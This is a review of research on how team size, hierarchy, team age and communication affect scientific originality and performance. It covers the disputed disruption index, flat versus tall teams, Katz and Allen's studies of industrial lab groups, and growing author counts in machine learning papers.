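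Supporters of small groups can reply that the same 12 mentees, under four leads with three each, would produce 7.3 survivors. This assumes that group size causes the whole gap and that there are enough jobs, which are scarce at present. The Transmitter reports that only about 26% of academic postdocs in the life sciences get faculty posts.

Mentees have a better chance of becoming leads if all groups are small, even if extra attention from their lead has no effect. If the number of leads stays constant, each lead is replaced by one successor, so one in 20 mentees can become a lead when every lead trains 20 people over a career, and one in eight can when every lead trains eight. Spreading the same mentees over more leads creates some of the posts they are competing for, although those posts need funding. This matters less if most mentees want other kinds of jobs.

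The most useful evidence for people who think organisation matters more than size is that, within big groups, survivors wrote more papers with their leads than dropouts did. A lead with 12 mentees could check which of them have gone months without a meeting or a joint project, and arrange for a postdoc to help them. But the survivors may have written more papers with their leads because their work was already going well, so the same attention might do less for the people who would otherwise leave.

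## Team size, hierarchy and the originality of research

Research on originality mostly compares paper teams, the people who write a paper together, rather than research groups. Its best-known result is that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. That result is now disputed because the index used to measure disruption is sensitive to the number of references a paper lists. Originality may depend more on how many team members help lead the work than on team size, although nobody has shown that shared leadership makes work more original.

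### How the disruption index works

Two papers can have the same number of citations and very different effects on their field. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) give an example from physics in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. A 1987 paper opened a new line of research by introducing a model of self-organised criticality, and most later papers cited it without citing the work it built on. A 1995 paper confirmed and extended an older line of research by reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate in sodium atoms, a state of matter that theorists had predicted in the 1920s. Later papers almost always cited it together with its predecessors.

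The disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith devised for patents, turns this difference into a number:

D = (n_F − n_B)/(n_F + n_B + n_R)

Here n_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and n_R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites both the paper and at least one of its references, to 1, when every later paper cites the paper but none of its references.

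Suppose ten later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. Five cite only the new paper, two cite both, and three cite only the references. The new paper scores (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3, which is mildly disruptive. The 1987 physics paper scored 0.86 and the 1995 paper −0.58.

Wu and colleagues checked the disruption index against expert opinion by asking 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers. The disruptive papers scored 0.215 on average, and the developing papers −0.011. A set of 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers averaged 0.10, a score that would put a paper among the 2% most disruptive.

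### Small teams and large teams

Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 65 million works: journal articles from 1954 to 2014, American patents, and software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In all three groups, larger teams produced less disruptive work. Of papers with one author, 8.6% were among the most disruptive 5% of all papers, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Yet papers with ten authors were 50% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

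The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which the database did not cover. The study therefore provides little evidence about machine learning.

Small teams also cited older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need a steady stream of funding and results, so failure hurts them more. Evans told UChicago News that funders should support many small and largely disconnected efforts and expect most to fail. Owen-Smith was more cautious, arguing in The Scientist that science needs a mix of large and small teams.

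One of the study's results complicates Evans's advice. Small teams that acknowledged money from large government funders were no more disruptive than large teams that did. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or small teams may feel bound to deliver what they proposed. Either way, a funder could pay for more small teams and still get cautious work.

People who write alone may differ from people who join large teams, so Wu and colleagues also compared each scientist's papers with one another. Disruption still fell as team size grew. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they estimated that nearly two thirds of the effect remained in these comparisons. But the same scientist may pursue an odd idea alone and join 12 colleagues for a clinical trial, so the comparisons don't account for some differences between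 projects.

Percentiles also make the effect look bigger than it does on the index itself, because most papers score very close to zero. In the 2019 data, a score of −0.0009 ranked at about the 46th percentile and a score of 0.0008 at about the 77th, so a change of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 could move a paper up about 31 percentile points.

### The dispute over reference lists

A long reference list can lower a paper's score even if its contribution is the same. Suppose the invented paper that scored 0.3 had also cited a well-known textbook. Two of the five papers that seemed to cite only the new paper also cite the textbook, and so do six papers that had not counted before.

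| | Original references | With the textbook added |
|---|---|---|
| Later papers that cite only the new paper | 5 | 3 |
| Later papers that cite it and its references | 2 | 4 |
| Later papers that cite only its references | 3 | 9 |
| Disruption index | 0.30 | −0.06 |

Larger teams cite more references, which affects comparisons of their disruption scores with those of smaller teams. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) examined 47 million publications and found that the average disruption score fell steeply until papers had about 30 references, then stayed near zero. The curve had much the same shape for teams of different sizes. They also cite 2025 work by Petersen and colleagues in which the link between team size and disruption largely disappeared after accounting for the numbers of references and citations.

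Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until their lists were as short as those of solo papers. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling, but the deletions may have contributed to this reversal. If a paper loses the reference it built on most, later papers that cited both works will appear to cite only the paper, and its disruption score will rise. Papers from large teams lost the most references. Huang and Xie describe the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof of a causal effect.

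They also proposed a new measure, 1D, which calculates the index separately for each reference and averages the results. Disruption measured this way rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. They tested 1D on six collections of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize papers. The recognised paper outscored an ordinary one in 94 to 98% of comparisons using 1D, compared with 26 to 79% using the original index.

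Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu was also an author of the 2019 study, so he was defending his own finding. They examined 511 Nobel Prize papers, of which 107 had negative scores on the original index, meaning that those papers developed earlier work. On 1D, 106 of the 107 scored as disruptive, including the sodium paper, which scored −0.55 on the original index in their data and +0.61 on 1D.

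They trace the problem to references with few citations. If N later papers cite the new paper, a of them also cite a given reference, and b papers cite the reference but not the new paper, the score for that reference is

d = (N − 2a)/(N + b)

The score can be negative only if more than half of the new paper's citations come from papers that also cite the reference, which is impossible when the reference has fewer than half as many citations as the new paper. If a reference has 100 citations, a new paper with 1,000 must score at least 0.8 against it, because at most 100 of the papers citing the new one can also cite the reference. A new paper with ten citations can score at most 0.09. A heavily cited paper therefore gets a high 1D score almost automatically, which would help to explain why the measure identifies prizewinners so well. It may also explain some of the rise with team size, because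 papers by large teams have more citations.

Lin and colleagues also showed that the test on breakthroughs measures how well an index separates famous papers from ordinary ones, whereas the dispute is about separating disruptive papers from developing ones. When they ignored the sign of the original index and kept only its size, its score for picking out Nobel papers rose from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

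Lin and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between journal articles with the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers with several authors were more likely than solo papers to fall in the bottom 5% of the original index, especially if they had ten or more authors. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. Lin and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the top 5%, which would be needed to support the claim that small teams disrupt. The work by Petersen and colleagues counts against that second claim.

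Repeating the original analysis on more papers cannot resolve this. *SciSciNet*, an open database for research on science, reproduced the fall in disruption across 48.6 million publications, but it used the same index, so its result is equally sensitive to reference lists.

Critics have raised similar doubts about a reported decline in disruption over the decades. In *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) note that longer reference lists and the growing number of citations may account for part of that decline. They add that the index has given mixed results when tested on landmark papers, and that researchers have not agreed on a better version.

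Bornmann and colleagues plan to ask immunologists which discoveries in their field were revolutionary, then check whether the papers reporting them have high disruption scores. They have email addresses for 18,139 immunologists and expect about 500 (2.8%) to reply. Until such results are available, a low disruption score is weak evidence that a paper is unoriginal.

### Citations per author

Large teams do better on total citations than on citations per author. Hsiehchen, Espinoza and Hsieh (2015), in *Multinational teams and diseconomies of scale in collaborative research*, found that citations per author fall as author lists grow, but that coauthors from other countries bring gains. Even with the 2.1-fold advantage in total citations that Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found for teams, a four-author paper would still have only about half as many citations per author as a solo paper.

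Dividing by the number of authors can be unfair to large teams. An author who spent two weeks on a paper counts as much as one who spent two years, and people on large teams may work on several papers at once.

Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, reviewed the research on team size in science and found no experiments that varied it. He also warned that studies of author lists include only teams that published, and that a team's size may have changed during the project. A paper with five authors may have had nine people working on it at some point. If solo projects fail more often than team projects, counting only the published ones will make solo work look better than it is.

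Cummings also found that larger teams tend to report poorer coordination, even though they publish more. How a team divides authority could affect both its coordination and its originality, so researchers who compare teams only by size may attribute the effects of hierarchy to size.

### Measuring who leads

In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) separated size from hierarchy by counting how many authors helped lead each paper. They collected 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, and grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same author did them.

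| Role | Activities in the statements |
|---|---|
| Leading | Conceive, design, lead, supervise, coordinate, interpret, write |
| Direct support | Help, assist, prepare, develop, collect, generate, purify, carry, do, perform, conduct, analyse |
| Indirect support | Participate, provide, contribute, comment, discuss, edit |

The L ratio is the share of a paper's authors who did any leading activity. A paper with six authors has a ratio of 0.5 if three of them lead and about 0.17 if only one does. Xu and colleagues call a team with a high ratio flat and one with a low ratio tall. The average in their statements was about 0.4.

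The L ratio counts writing as leading, so a student who helps write up a study raises the ratio even if the PI chose the question. *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses the ratio to compare teams in East Asia with others, mentions a stricter definition that counts only people who conceived and designed the experiments as leads. Under the wider definition, some of the apparent benefit of flat teams could come from shared writing, which Haeussler and Sauermann also linked to more citations.

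Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the ratio for another 16.4 million papers published between 1950 and 2015. The model used information such as each author's years of publishing, number of papers and citations, and the overlap between the new paper's references and those in their earlier work. About 79% of the authors it labelled as leads had reported a leading role, and it correctly identified about 79% of all authors who had reported one.

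The model's predicted L ratios had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ones, so they accounted for about 44% of the variation between teams. Random errors would usually make the effect of hierarchy look smaller than it is. But the errors may not be random, because the model infers authority partly from experience. It could predict a flat structure for a team of three veterans even if one of them made every decision. The statements also come from four journals since 2003, and a chemistry team in 1955 may have worked quite differently.

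### What flat and tall teams produce

Small teams tend to be flatter, partly because of arithmetic. If at least one author led the work, the ratio of leaders to all authors is at least 0.5 on a two-person paper but can be as low as 0.1 on a ten-person paper. Xu and colleagues therefore compared teams of the same size. They also compared papers by the same author and controlled for field, funding and the authors' career ages.

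| Outcome | Flat teams | Tall teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the paper is among the 10% most novel | Higher | Lower |
| Tendency to develop existing ideas | Lower | Higher |
| Citations in the first ten years | Fewer | More |
| Citations after 20 years | More | Fewer |
| Papers per year by lead authors | Fewer | More |
| Papers per year by support authors | More | Fewer |

"Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation" measures novelty by how rarely a paper's topics appear together, without using the disruption index. Its result on developing existing ideas is less secure because it uses that index with the sign reversed, and the listed controls omit the number of references. The results on novelty and long-term citations are therefore better evidence that flat teams do more original work.

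In *Supplementary Information for Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu and colleagues suggest that turning a support author into a lead may raise novelty more than changing team size. If that is right, some of the apparent disadvantage of large teams comes from their hierarchy, and a team could become more original without losing members.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the causality of these patterns "remains unclear". A scientist with an unusual idea may form a flat team because they need several colleagues to help decide what to study. The same scientist may later use a more hierarchical team for a follow-up study, whose tasks are already well defined. The more unusual paper would then come from the flatter team even if hierarchy had no effect on originality. Comparing papers by the same author cannot rule this out, because the projects still differ.

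The productivity figures have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues counted all the papers an author published in the same year, not just those written with that team. A PI who wins a large grant may publish more and also hire people for narrow supporting tasks, so the grant could explain both the output and the hierarchy. They controlled for recorded grants, which reduces this problem, but many grants are missing from the records.

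### The case for hierarchy

A team with one lead can decide quickly. On a six-author paper, 15 pairs of people may need to agree if everyone shares in planning, but only five if one person plans and the others report to that person. This helps most when the plan is unlikely to change, as in a study that runs the same test on thousands of samples. Xu and colleagues accept that a hierarchy may sometimes be the most efficient way to divide the work.

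Hierarchy also benefits lead authors, who publish more papers in tall teams and whose papers attract citations sooner. A PI whose grant is up for renewal in four years benefits little from citations that arrive after 20 years. Hierarchy is less favourable for junior members, since support authors publish less in tall teams and gain less experience of choosing research questions.

Whether a funder should prefer flat teams depends on its goals. Early citations may be a reasonable goal for research that others need soon, such as work on a current epidemic. Novelty also doesn't guarantee quality. Two topics may rarely appear together because they have little to do with each other. But the long-term citations suggest that flat teams' papers had value beyond their novelty.

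### Growing a group while juniors lead

A research group can grow without its paper teams becoming larger or more hierarchical. For example, a PI with 12 mentees might plan and write every paper, with five members supporting each project. Each paper then has six authors, one of whom leads, and an L ratio of 0.17. If the PI instead divides the same 12 people into four projects of three, a postdoc and a student on each project could help design the study and write the paper while the third member supports them. Each paper then has four authors including the PI, three of whom lead, and an L ratio of 0.75.

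Xu and colleagues recommend giving junior scientists leading roles, because a PI can do this by reorganising the work, whereas changing a team's size or age means hiring or dismissing people. For a group that is about to grow, their results suggest putting newcomers on small projects that they help to shape, instead of adding them to a project that already has a plan.

Such a change would achieve little if it happened only on paper. A PI could list every student under "designed the study" after a single meeting, and the L ratio would rise without any student gaining more say in the research. In a real leading role, a junior member can propose a question, argue against the PI's plan and decide what to do when an experiment fails.

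It could also take more of the PI's time, because helping a student choose a good question takes longer than assigning one, at least in the first year, and the PI would have four sets of plans to discuss instead of one. In Japan's basic biology labs, involving PhD students in planning brought no further gain, which is another reason to start with postdocs.

It is plausible but unproven that flat teams benefit the careers of junior scientists. Xu and colleagues report that future Nobel laureates were 42.4% more likely than other scientists to have written their first paper in a flat team. But many laureates started decades ago, when flat teams were more common; the share of papers with an L ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. A fair comparison would match laureates with scientists who started in the same years. Talented students may also get leading roles because their supervisors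 already trust them.

The PI may still publish fewer papers. Xu and colleagues found that the same people published less in years when they led flatter teams. A university that promotes PIs for their annual output therefore gives them a reason to keep the leading roles for themselves.

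## Team age and communication in industrial research laboratories

Company managers choose who works on each project and judge the results themselves. They can also keep the same engineers together for ten years, much longer than most students or postdocs stay in a university lab. This makes industrial laboratories a good place to study how a group changes as its members keep working together.

The best-known finding is that project groups improve for a year or two, hold steady, and decline after about five years as their members talk less to other people. Most of the detailed evidence comes from one laboratory, and later studies did not consistently find the decline.

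### Fifty project groups in one laboratory

Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen of MIT studied groups at the research and development site of a large American corporation. In *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), they looked for signs of the syndrome in groups that had been together for a long time. In engineering, "not invented here" is the attitude of a group that thinks it has a monopoly on knowledge in its area and ignores outside ideas. Katz analysed the same groups in more detail, and both studies appeared in journals in 1982.

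The site had 345 engineers and scientists in 61 project groups of three to 15 people, and nobody belonged to more than one group. Katz and Allen obtained complete data on 50 groups. They defined a group's age as the average time its current members had spent on the project, so an old project can have a young group. Katz mentions an electronics company that had worked on a flat television tube for over 25 years, though the team's members had spent an average of 2.3 years on it.

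Seven department managers and two laboratory directors rated the projects they knew on a seven-point scale. They considered schedules, budgets, innovativeness, adaptability and cooperation with other parts of the company. An average of 4.7 people rated each project, and their ratings agreed well.

| Average time on the project | Groups | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 years | 10 | 4.29 |
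| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 10 | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 10 | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 10 | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 10 | 4.07 |

None of the ten oldest groups received an above-average rating. Katz and Allen summarised the pattern with a curve:

P = 4.89 · t^0.27 · e^(−0.10t)

Here P is the rating and t is the group's age in years. The power term rises quickly at first and then more slowly, as members learn to work together. The exponential term falls by about 10% a year, which Katz and Allen thought might reflect the "not invented here" attitude. The curve peaks at 0.27/0.10 = 2.7 years, with a rating of 4.9, and falls to 4.6 at five years and 3.3 at ten.

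Katz and Allen reported that this curve accounted for over 80% of the variation in performance, but they had first smoothed the data with a moving average, which removes most of the differences between individual groups. When Katz fitted a simple curve to the original ratings, the correlation was 0.29, so group age accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The five age bands in the table account for about 20%. Group age may therefore matter on average, but it does not predict a particular group's performance well.

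### How communication changed with group age

On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the engineers and scientists listed everyone they had talked to about work. The response rate was 93%, and both people reported 68% of the conversations within the laboratory. These records are probably more reliable than people's memories of how often they talk to someone.

The oldest groups had less contact with professionals outside the company and with other divisions, such as marketing and manufacturing, than the middle-aged groups did. Contact with the rest of the laboratory and with suppliers did not differ clearly by group age. Members of older groups also talked less to one another, although Katz and Allen had expected them to talk more. Perhaps each member had settled into a speciality and no longer needed much help from the others.

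How much group members talked depended more on the group's age than on their own time in it. Katz found that, in groups of similar age, engineers with more than five years on a project communicated about as much as newer colleagues. Newcomers to an old group apparently talked as little as its veterans.

A building's layout also affects who talks to whom. In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), Allen reported that the chance of two engineers discussing technical matters at least once a week fell steeply over the first 30 metres between their desks, then levelled off at a low rate. Companies often seat collaborators near one another, so shared work may explain part of this pattern. But a group that moves to its own corridor could lose contact with other groups even if its members remain just as open to new ideas.

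Less communication may explain why old groups received lower ratings, but the evidence is weak. Once Katz accounted for communication, group age no longer improved the prediction of ratings by a statistically significant amount. However, he tested this separately for research, development and technical service projects, with only 12 to 21 groups of each kind, so he could have missed even a sizeable effect. In technical service, adding group age raised the share of variation explained from about 14% to 31%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

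The ratings also overlap with the communication records, since managers considered how well a group cooperated with other parts of the company. A development group that seldom spoke to marketing could be rated lower even if its technical work had not declined. Managers may also underrate groups they rarely hear from.

### Gatekeepers and the kind of project

Some people in a laboratory talk a lot with both colleagues and outsiders. Allen and the management researcher Michael Tushman called them gatekeepers, because they bring in outside knowledge and explain it in terms their colleagues understand. In *External Communication and Project Performance*, Katz and Tushman (1979) looked for gatekeepers in the same laboratory, counting anyone in the top fifth both for communication within their department and for communication outside the company.

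Projects with gatekeepers received slightly higher ratings overall, at 4.70 compared with 4.53, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The results varied with the kind of work.

| Kind of project | Aim | Projects with a gatekeeper | Projects without | Ratings where there was a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | New knowledge or concepts | 5 | 9 | Lower |
| Development | A new product or process | 8 | 15 | Higher |
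| Technical service | Cheaper or better versions of existing products and processes | 7 | 16 | No detectable difference |

Katz and Tushman attribute the contrast to how easily outsiders can understand the work. A scientist who studies the physics of glass can discuss it with scientists at any company, so each member of a research team can learn directly from outsiders. A development engineer's problem depends on the company's own products, machines and habits, so outside advice may be useless until someone who knows both the company and the outside field translates it. Technical service uses familiar technology, and senior managers may know enough to bring in whatever information the group needs.

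Gatekeepers also seemed to help their colleagues benefit from contact with outsiders. When a development project had a gatekeeper, its ratings tended to be higher the more outside contact the other members had, whereas projects without a gatekeeper tended to have lower ratings with more outside contact. The gatekeeper may have taught colleagues whom to ask and how to describe a problem.

A supervisor could not act as a gatekeeper just by talking to more outsiders. When supervisors of development projects were not gatekeepers, their projects tended to be rated lower the more contact they had with outsiders. But at least 70% of the gatekeepers in each kind of project were supervisors, so one person can do both jobs if they also talk regularly with their colleagues.

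These comparisons involve very few projects, particularly in research, where only five had a gatekeeper. They also don't show that appointing a gatekeeper would improve a development project, because an excellent engineer may attract outside contacts and raise the quality of the work in other ways. But they suggest one possible reason for the low ratings of old development groups, since none of the five groups whose members had averaged at least five years together had a gatekeeper.

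### Whether the oldest groups were weaker to begin with

Selection could explain the low ratings of old groups even if staying together did no harm. Managers may take people from successful teams to start new projects and leave unsuccessful teams intact. The teams that stayed together longest would then tend to be the weaker ones.

Katz and Allen checked some alternative explanations. Groups that had worked together longer also had older members. But among groups that had averaged at least 2.5 years together, the correlation between members' ages and performance fell to only −0.08 after they accounted for time on the project. Time on the project still had a correlation of −0.28 with performance after they accounted for age.

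Katz later found that, over five years, 15% of the engineers from middle-aged groups and 13% of those from the oldest groups had become laboratory supervisors or managers. The company had also introduced a separate promotion ladder for technical experts, and had promoted 12% of the engineers from middle-aged groups and 19% of those from the oldest groups on it. It evidently did not regard people from the oldest groups as less able.

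The older groups' projects may still have been less promising. A group that has worked on one kind of fibre for eight years may have already solved the easier problems, and a new team might do no better with those that remain. Katz could not account for the stage a project had reached.

Katz also observed each group only once, so the study did not show any group declining. If the ten oldest groups had been mediocre from the start, the table would look the same. Katz acknowledged this and called for studies that follow groups over time.

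### Other studies of group age

According to Katz and Allen, three earlier studies had found a similar rise and fall in performance, but the peak came at different times. Herbert Shepard found in 1956 that performance was highest when members had worked together for an average of about 16 months. A 1970 study of 49 groups at an oil company found a peak at three to four years. In *Scientists in Organizations* (1966), Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews put the peak at about four years or slightly later, and also found that old groups became isolated from outside information. The agreement among these studies makes the rise and fall more credible, but the different peaks are a reason not to treat five years as a limit for every laboratory.

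Katz later surveyed project groups in ten American companies and analysed the 71 in which everyone reported to the same manager (*The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses*, 1983). In 25 of them, the members had averaged at least five years together. Many of these groups performed as well as younger ones, and the range of ratings was much the same at every age.

This result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Katz had changed the question and managers in the ten companies rated each group against what they expected of it. If managers expect less from an old group, it can meet their expectations and still do worse than a young one. But Katz did not show that their expectations had fallen, so the second study still weakens the case for a general decline. *Project team aging* (Allen, 1987) also reported a failure to replicate the effect.

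More recent evidence comes from academic papers. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Fresh teams are associated with original and multidisciplinary research*, called a paper's team fresher if fewer of its authors had worked together before. Papers by fresher teams were more original on average and influenced a wider range of fields, and both links were stronger in larger teams. New team members predicted originality better than new pairings among existing members.

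This fits the idea that newcomers bring different knowledge, but it doesn't confirm the decline in industrial groups. A company group may work together every day for six years, while three coauthors may have worked together on only one earlier paper. Zeng and colleagues also measured originality with the disruption index, which is sensitive to the length of reference lists. A scientist with an unusual idea may also look for new collaborators because the usual ones lack the right skills, and the idea would then explain both the new team and the paper's originality.

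### How team age can look like an effect of size

When a company group grows, its average age usually falls because the new members have spent no time on the project. Suppose six engineers have worked together for six years, and their manager adds six newcomers. The group's average age falls to three years, and its predicted rating on Katz and Allen's curve rises from 4.4 to 4.9. Replacing three of the original six with newcomers would also cut the average age to three years, so the curve would predict the same improvement without any growth. A higher rating after the expansion therefore wouldn't show that 12 people work better together than six.

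The opposite happens when a company stops hiring. People leave, nobody replaces them, and the group becomes smaller and older. If its work then gets worse, the decline would look like an effect of size in a comparison of large and small groups. In companies, these two effects would make large groups look better than they are.

Differences in group size probably don't explain the results from the ten companies, where groups had 3 to 22 members and Katz found that size was unrelated to the other main measures. In the original laboratory, he compared the effect of group age with the effects of members' ages and their years at the company, but did not report a comparison with the effect of size.

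In a university lab, the PI's long stay also distorts the average. If a PI has run a lab for 20 years and the students have been there for two years on average, the group average is eight years with two students and 3.6 with ten. The smaller lab appears more than twice as old, although its students are just as new. Researchers who compare labs should record when each member joined and look at the PI and the mentees separately.

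### Rotation, newcomers and outside contact

Managers often don't know how long their groups have worked together. *Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity* (Katz, 1982) reports that many were surprised to learn that any of their teams had averaged five years or more together. A lead can work out a team's average from a list of joining dates.

If every member stays for T years and arrivals are evenly spread, the average time in the group is T/2. Four-year stays give an average of two years, which falls in the best-rated range in Katz and Allen's table. One-year stays give an average of six months, a range where groups were also rated low, presumably because members were still learning the work and getting to know one another. Rotating people too quickly could therefore do as much harm as never rotating them.

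Katz recommends adding newcomers regularly and moving some long-serving members to other projects. The evidence doesn't show whether it is better to replace people gradually or several at once. Katz and Allen at first found that groups did best with a moderate mix of newcomers and veterans. But older groups tend to have more varied lengths of service, and when Katz accounted for this, no clear relation between the mix and performance remained.

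One newcomer may not change a long-standing group much, since newcomers in such groups seem to have communicated as little as everyone else. A lead could bring in two or three people at a time and encourage them to keep their outside contacts. It would also help to ask them what they find odd about the group's methods before they get used to them.

The most useful kind of outside contact depends on the type of work. If Katz and Tushman are right, members of a research group should each talk to outsiders directly. A lead who attends all the conferences and handles every collaboration may be well informed while the rest of the group becomes isolated. A development group may gain more from one person who knows both the company and the wider field. Allen's work on distance suggests that moving desks is a cheap way to increase contact with other groups in the same building.

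Sometimes nobody can join or leave a group. In the old groups that did well, members rated their managers highly for setting goals, obtaining resources, settling conflicts and monitoring progress, though they may have credited their managers for success that had other causes. Managers who involved members most in decisions were less effective with old groups, and Katz found that old groups with more autonomy performed worse. Katz therefore advises firmer direction for groups that have been together for more than five years. Firmer direction may not suit work that has to be original, since teams with little hierarchy write more novel papers.

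## Author counts and industrial teams in machine learning

Companies and universities publish at the same machine learning conferences, so their teams are easier to compare there than in most fields. The typical paper has gained about two authors since the early 2000s, and author counts have recently grown faster on company papers than on university papers. But the longest author lists come from many groups working together, so they are weak evidence of how many people one lead can direct. It is also unclear whether larger teams do better research, because the companies with the largest teams usually have the most computing power.

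### Authors per paper

The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The mean number of authors per accepted NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, measured the change in author counts among ICLR submissions and among all computer science preprints on arXiv. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) covers 13 AI conferences. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied preprints in arXiv's artificial intelligence category.

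| Papers | Period | Mean authors per paper |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, accepted | 1987 to 2024 | Roughly tripled |
| ICLR, submitted | 2017 to 2025 | Rose by 44% |
| AAAI and IJCAI (general AI conferences) | 2000–2004 to 2020–2024 | 2.50 to 4.54 |
| SIGIR and WWW (search and the web) | 2000–2004 to 2020–2024 | 3.10 to 5.13 |
| AI preprints | 2021 to 2025 | 4.38 to 5.55 |
| All computer science preprints | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 2.64 to 4.75 |

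*ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), a personal analysis, gives averages of 4.50 authors per paper for NeurIPS, 4.45 for ICML and 5.01 for ICLR. These figures combine all years, so they probably understate the length of recent author lists. The ICLR average also doesn't match the analysis's own breakdown, which implies about 5.1 authors for accepted papers and 4.7 when rejected papers are included. The medians, however, are four or five for every kind of paper, which agrees with the scholarly study of 13 conferences, where the medians of five AI subfields averaged 4.4 in 2020–2024.

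### Typical papers and very long author lists

The typical conference paper has more authors than it did 20 years ago, and the rise in the mean is not mainly due to a few papers with very long author lists. At SIGIR and WWW, the mean in 2020–2024 was 5.1 authors and the median was 5, so such papers had little effect on the mean.

Very long author lists have become more common. One computer vision paper from 2022 has 100 authors because it summarises a set of research competitions and credits the teams that took part. A paper on a multilingual collection of training text has 54 authors from universities and companies in several countries, and one on tests for language-generation systems has 77.

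These lists matter more for companies. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to sort preprints by their authors' employers. The next table includes standard deviations, which measure how much team sizes vary, calculated from the paper's standard errors and sample sizes.

| Authors' employers | Mean, 2021 | Mean, 2025 | Standard deviation, 2021 | Standard deviation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
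| Universities only | 3.84 | 4.77 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Companies only | 4.63 | 7.73 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Both | 5.70 | 7.01 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Among papers written jointly by companies and universities, the mean rose by 1.3 authors and the spread stayed the same, which is consistent with most teams growing slightly. Among papers by companies alone, the spread became eight times as large, so some of the growth must come from a few papers with very long author lists. The spread for company papers was even larger in 2024, at about 34. Two papers with 1,000 authors each, out of that year's 1,902 company papers, could have produced nearly all of that spread, and they would have raised the mean by about one author.

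University teams grew too, so companies alone cannot explain the overall rise. Maganur and Kejriwal also estimate that the share of papers with at least one company author was about 36% in both 2021 and 2025. That figure accounts for employers missing from their data, and it is rough because they checked only 50 of the unclassified papers from each year by hand.

### The fall and return of single-author papers

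Single-author papers had become rare by the early 2020s. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that 99% of recent papers at the three main natural language processing conferences have two or more authors. In *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, Alsudais (2026) found that the single-author share of arXiv preprints in all fields fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024. In computer science, it fell by almost nine percentage points.

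The share then began to rise, reaching 17.0% of all preprints in the third quarter of 2026. In computer science it rose by 0.9 points in 2025 and by another 2.0 points in early 2026. Alsudais suggests that AI tools may let people work without co-authors, but did not test this explanation.

Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the number of preprints with several authors still grew by 17%, while the number with one author grew by 44%. The extra solo papers may come largely from people who would otherwise have published nothing, and many of these papers may never pass peer review at a conference. The trend towards solo papers could also reverse again, because in October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, and a team can get round that limit by taking turns to submit.

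### Why an author list is not one lead's group

A company's report on a large AI model can list hundreds of people from the part of the company that built it. Many of them may never have met. Some collect and clean the training data, some keep thousands of chips running, and others test the finished model or prepare it for customers.

If the report on such a project has 200 authors and nobody directs more than eight people, at least 25 of the authors must direct others, since everyone except the person in charge needs someone to report to. Those who direct others must form at least three levels, with some leads directing other leads. A PI who expanded a lab from eight students to 200 without adding leads would have a very different organisation from this one.

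A credit section that names sub-teams and their leads is a better guide to group size than the author list, but someone listed as the lead for evaluation may have coordinated 30 people for two months without supervising any of them week to week. Engineers may also appear under several headings, so adding up the sub-teams would count them more than once. To learn how many people each lead directed, a researcher would need the company's staff records from the project period.

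The same caution applies to consortia. The 54 people behind the multilingual text collection worked for many institutions. Such a project can succeed because its members already have managers at their own institutions, so its success is not evidence that one person could supervise them all.

### Why author lists have grown

Larger experiments are one plausible reason that author lists in AI have grown. Training a large model takes specialists in data, software and hardware, and building a multilingual test takes people who know the languages. AI preprints also listed under computational linguistics averaged 6.0 authors, compared with 5.0 for those also listed under machine learning. But author lists have grown even where experiments need few machines or none. Li and colleagues found that mean team size rose by 25% in mathematics and 55% in physics between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, compared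 with 87% in AI. Part of the growth in AI probably has a cause common to several fields.

*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) found that the mean number of authors per paper in computer science rose from 2.6 in 2000 to 4.6 in 2024. Collaboration between disciplines, one explanation the paper considers, may account for part of the increase. A paper on diagnosing cancer from scans, for instance, needs doctors as well as programmers.

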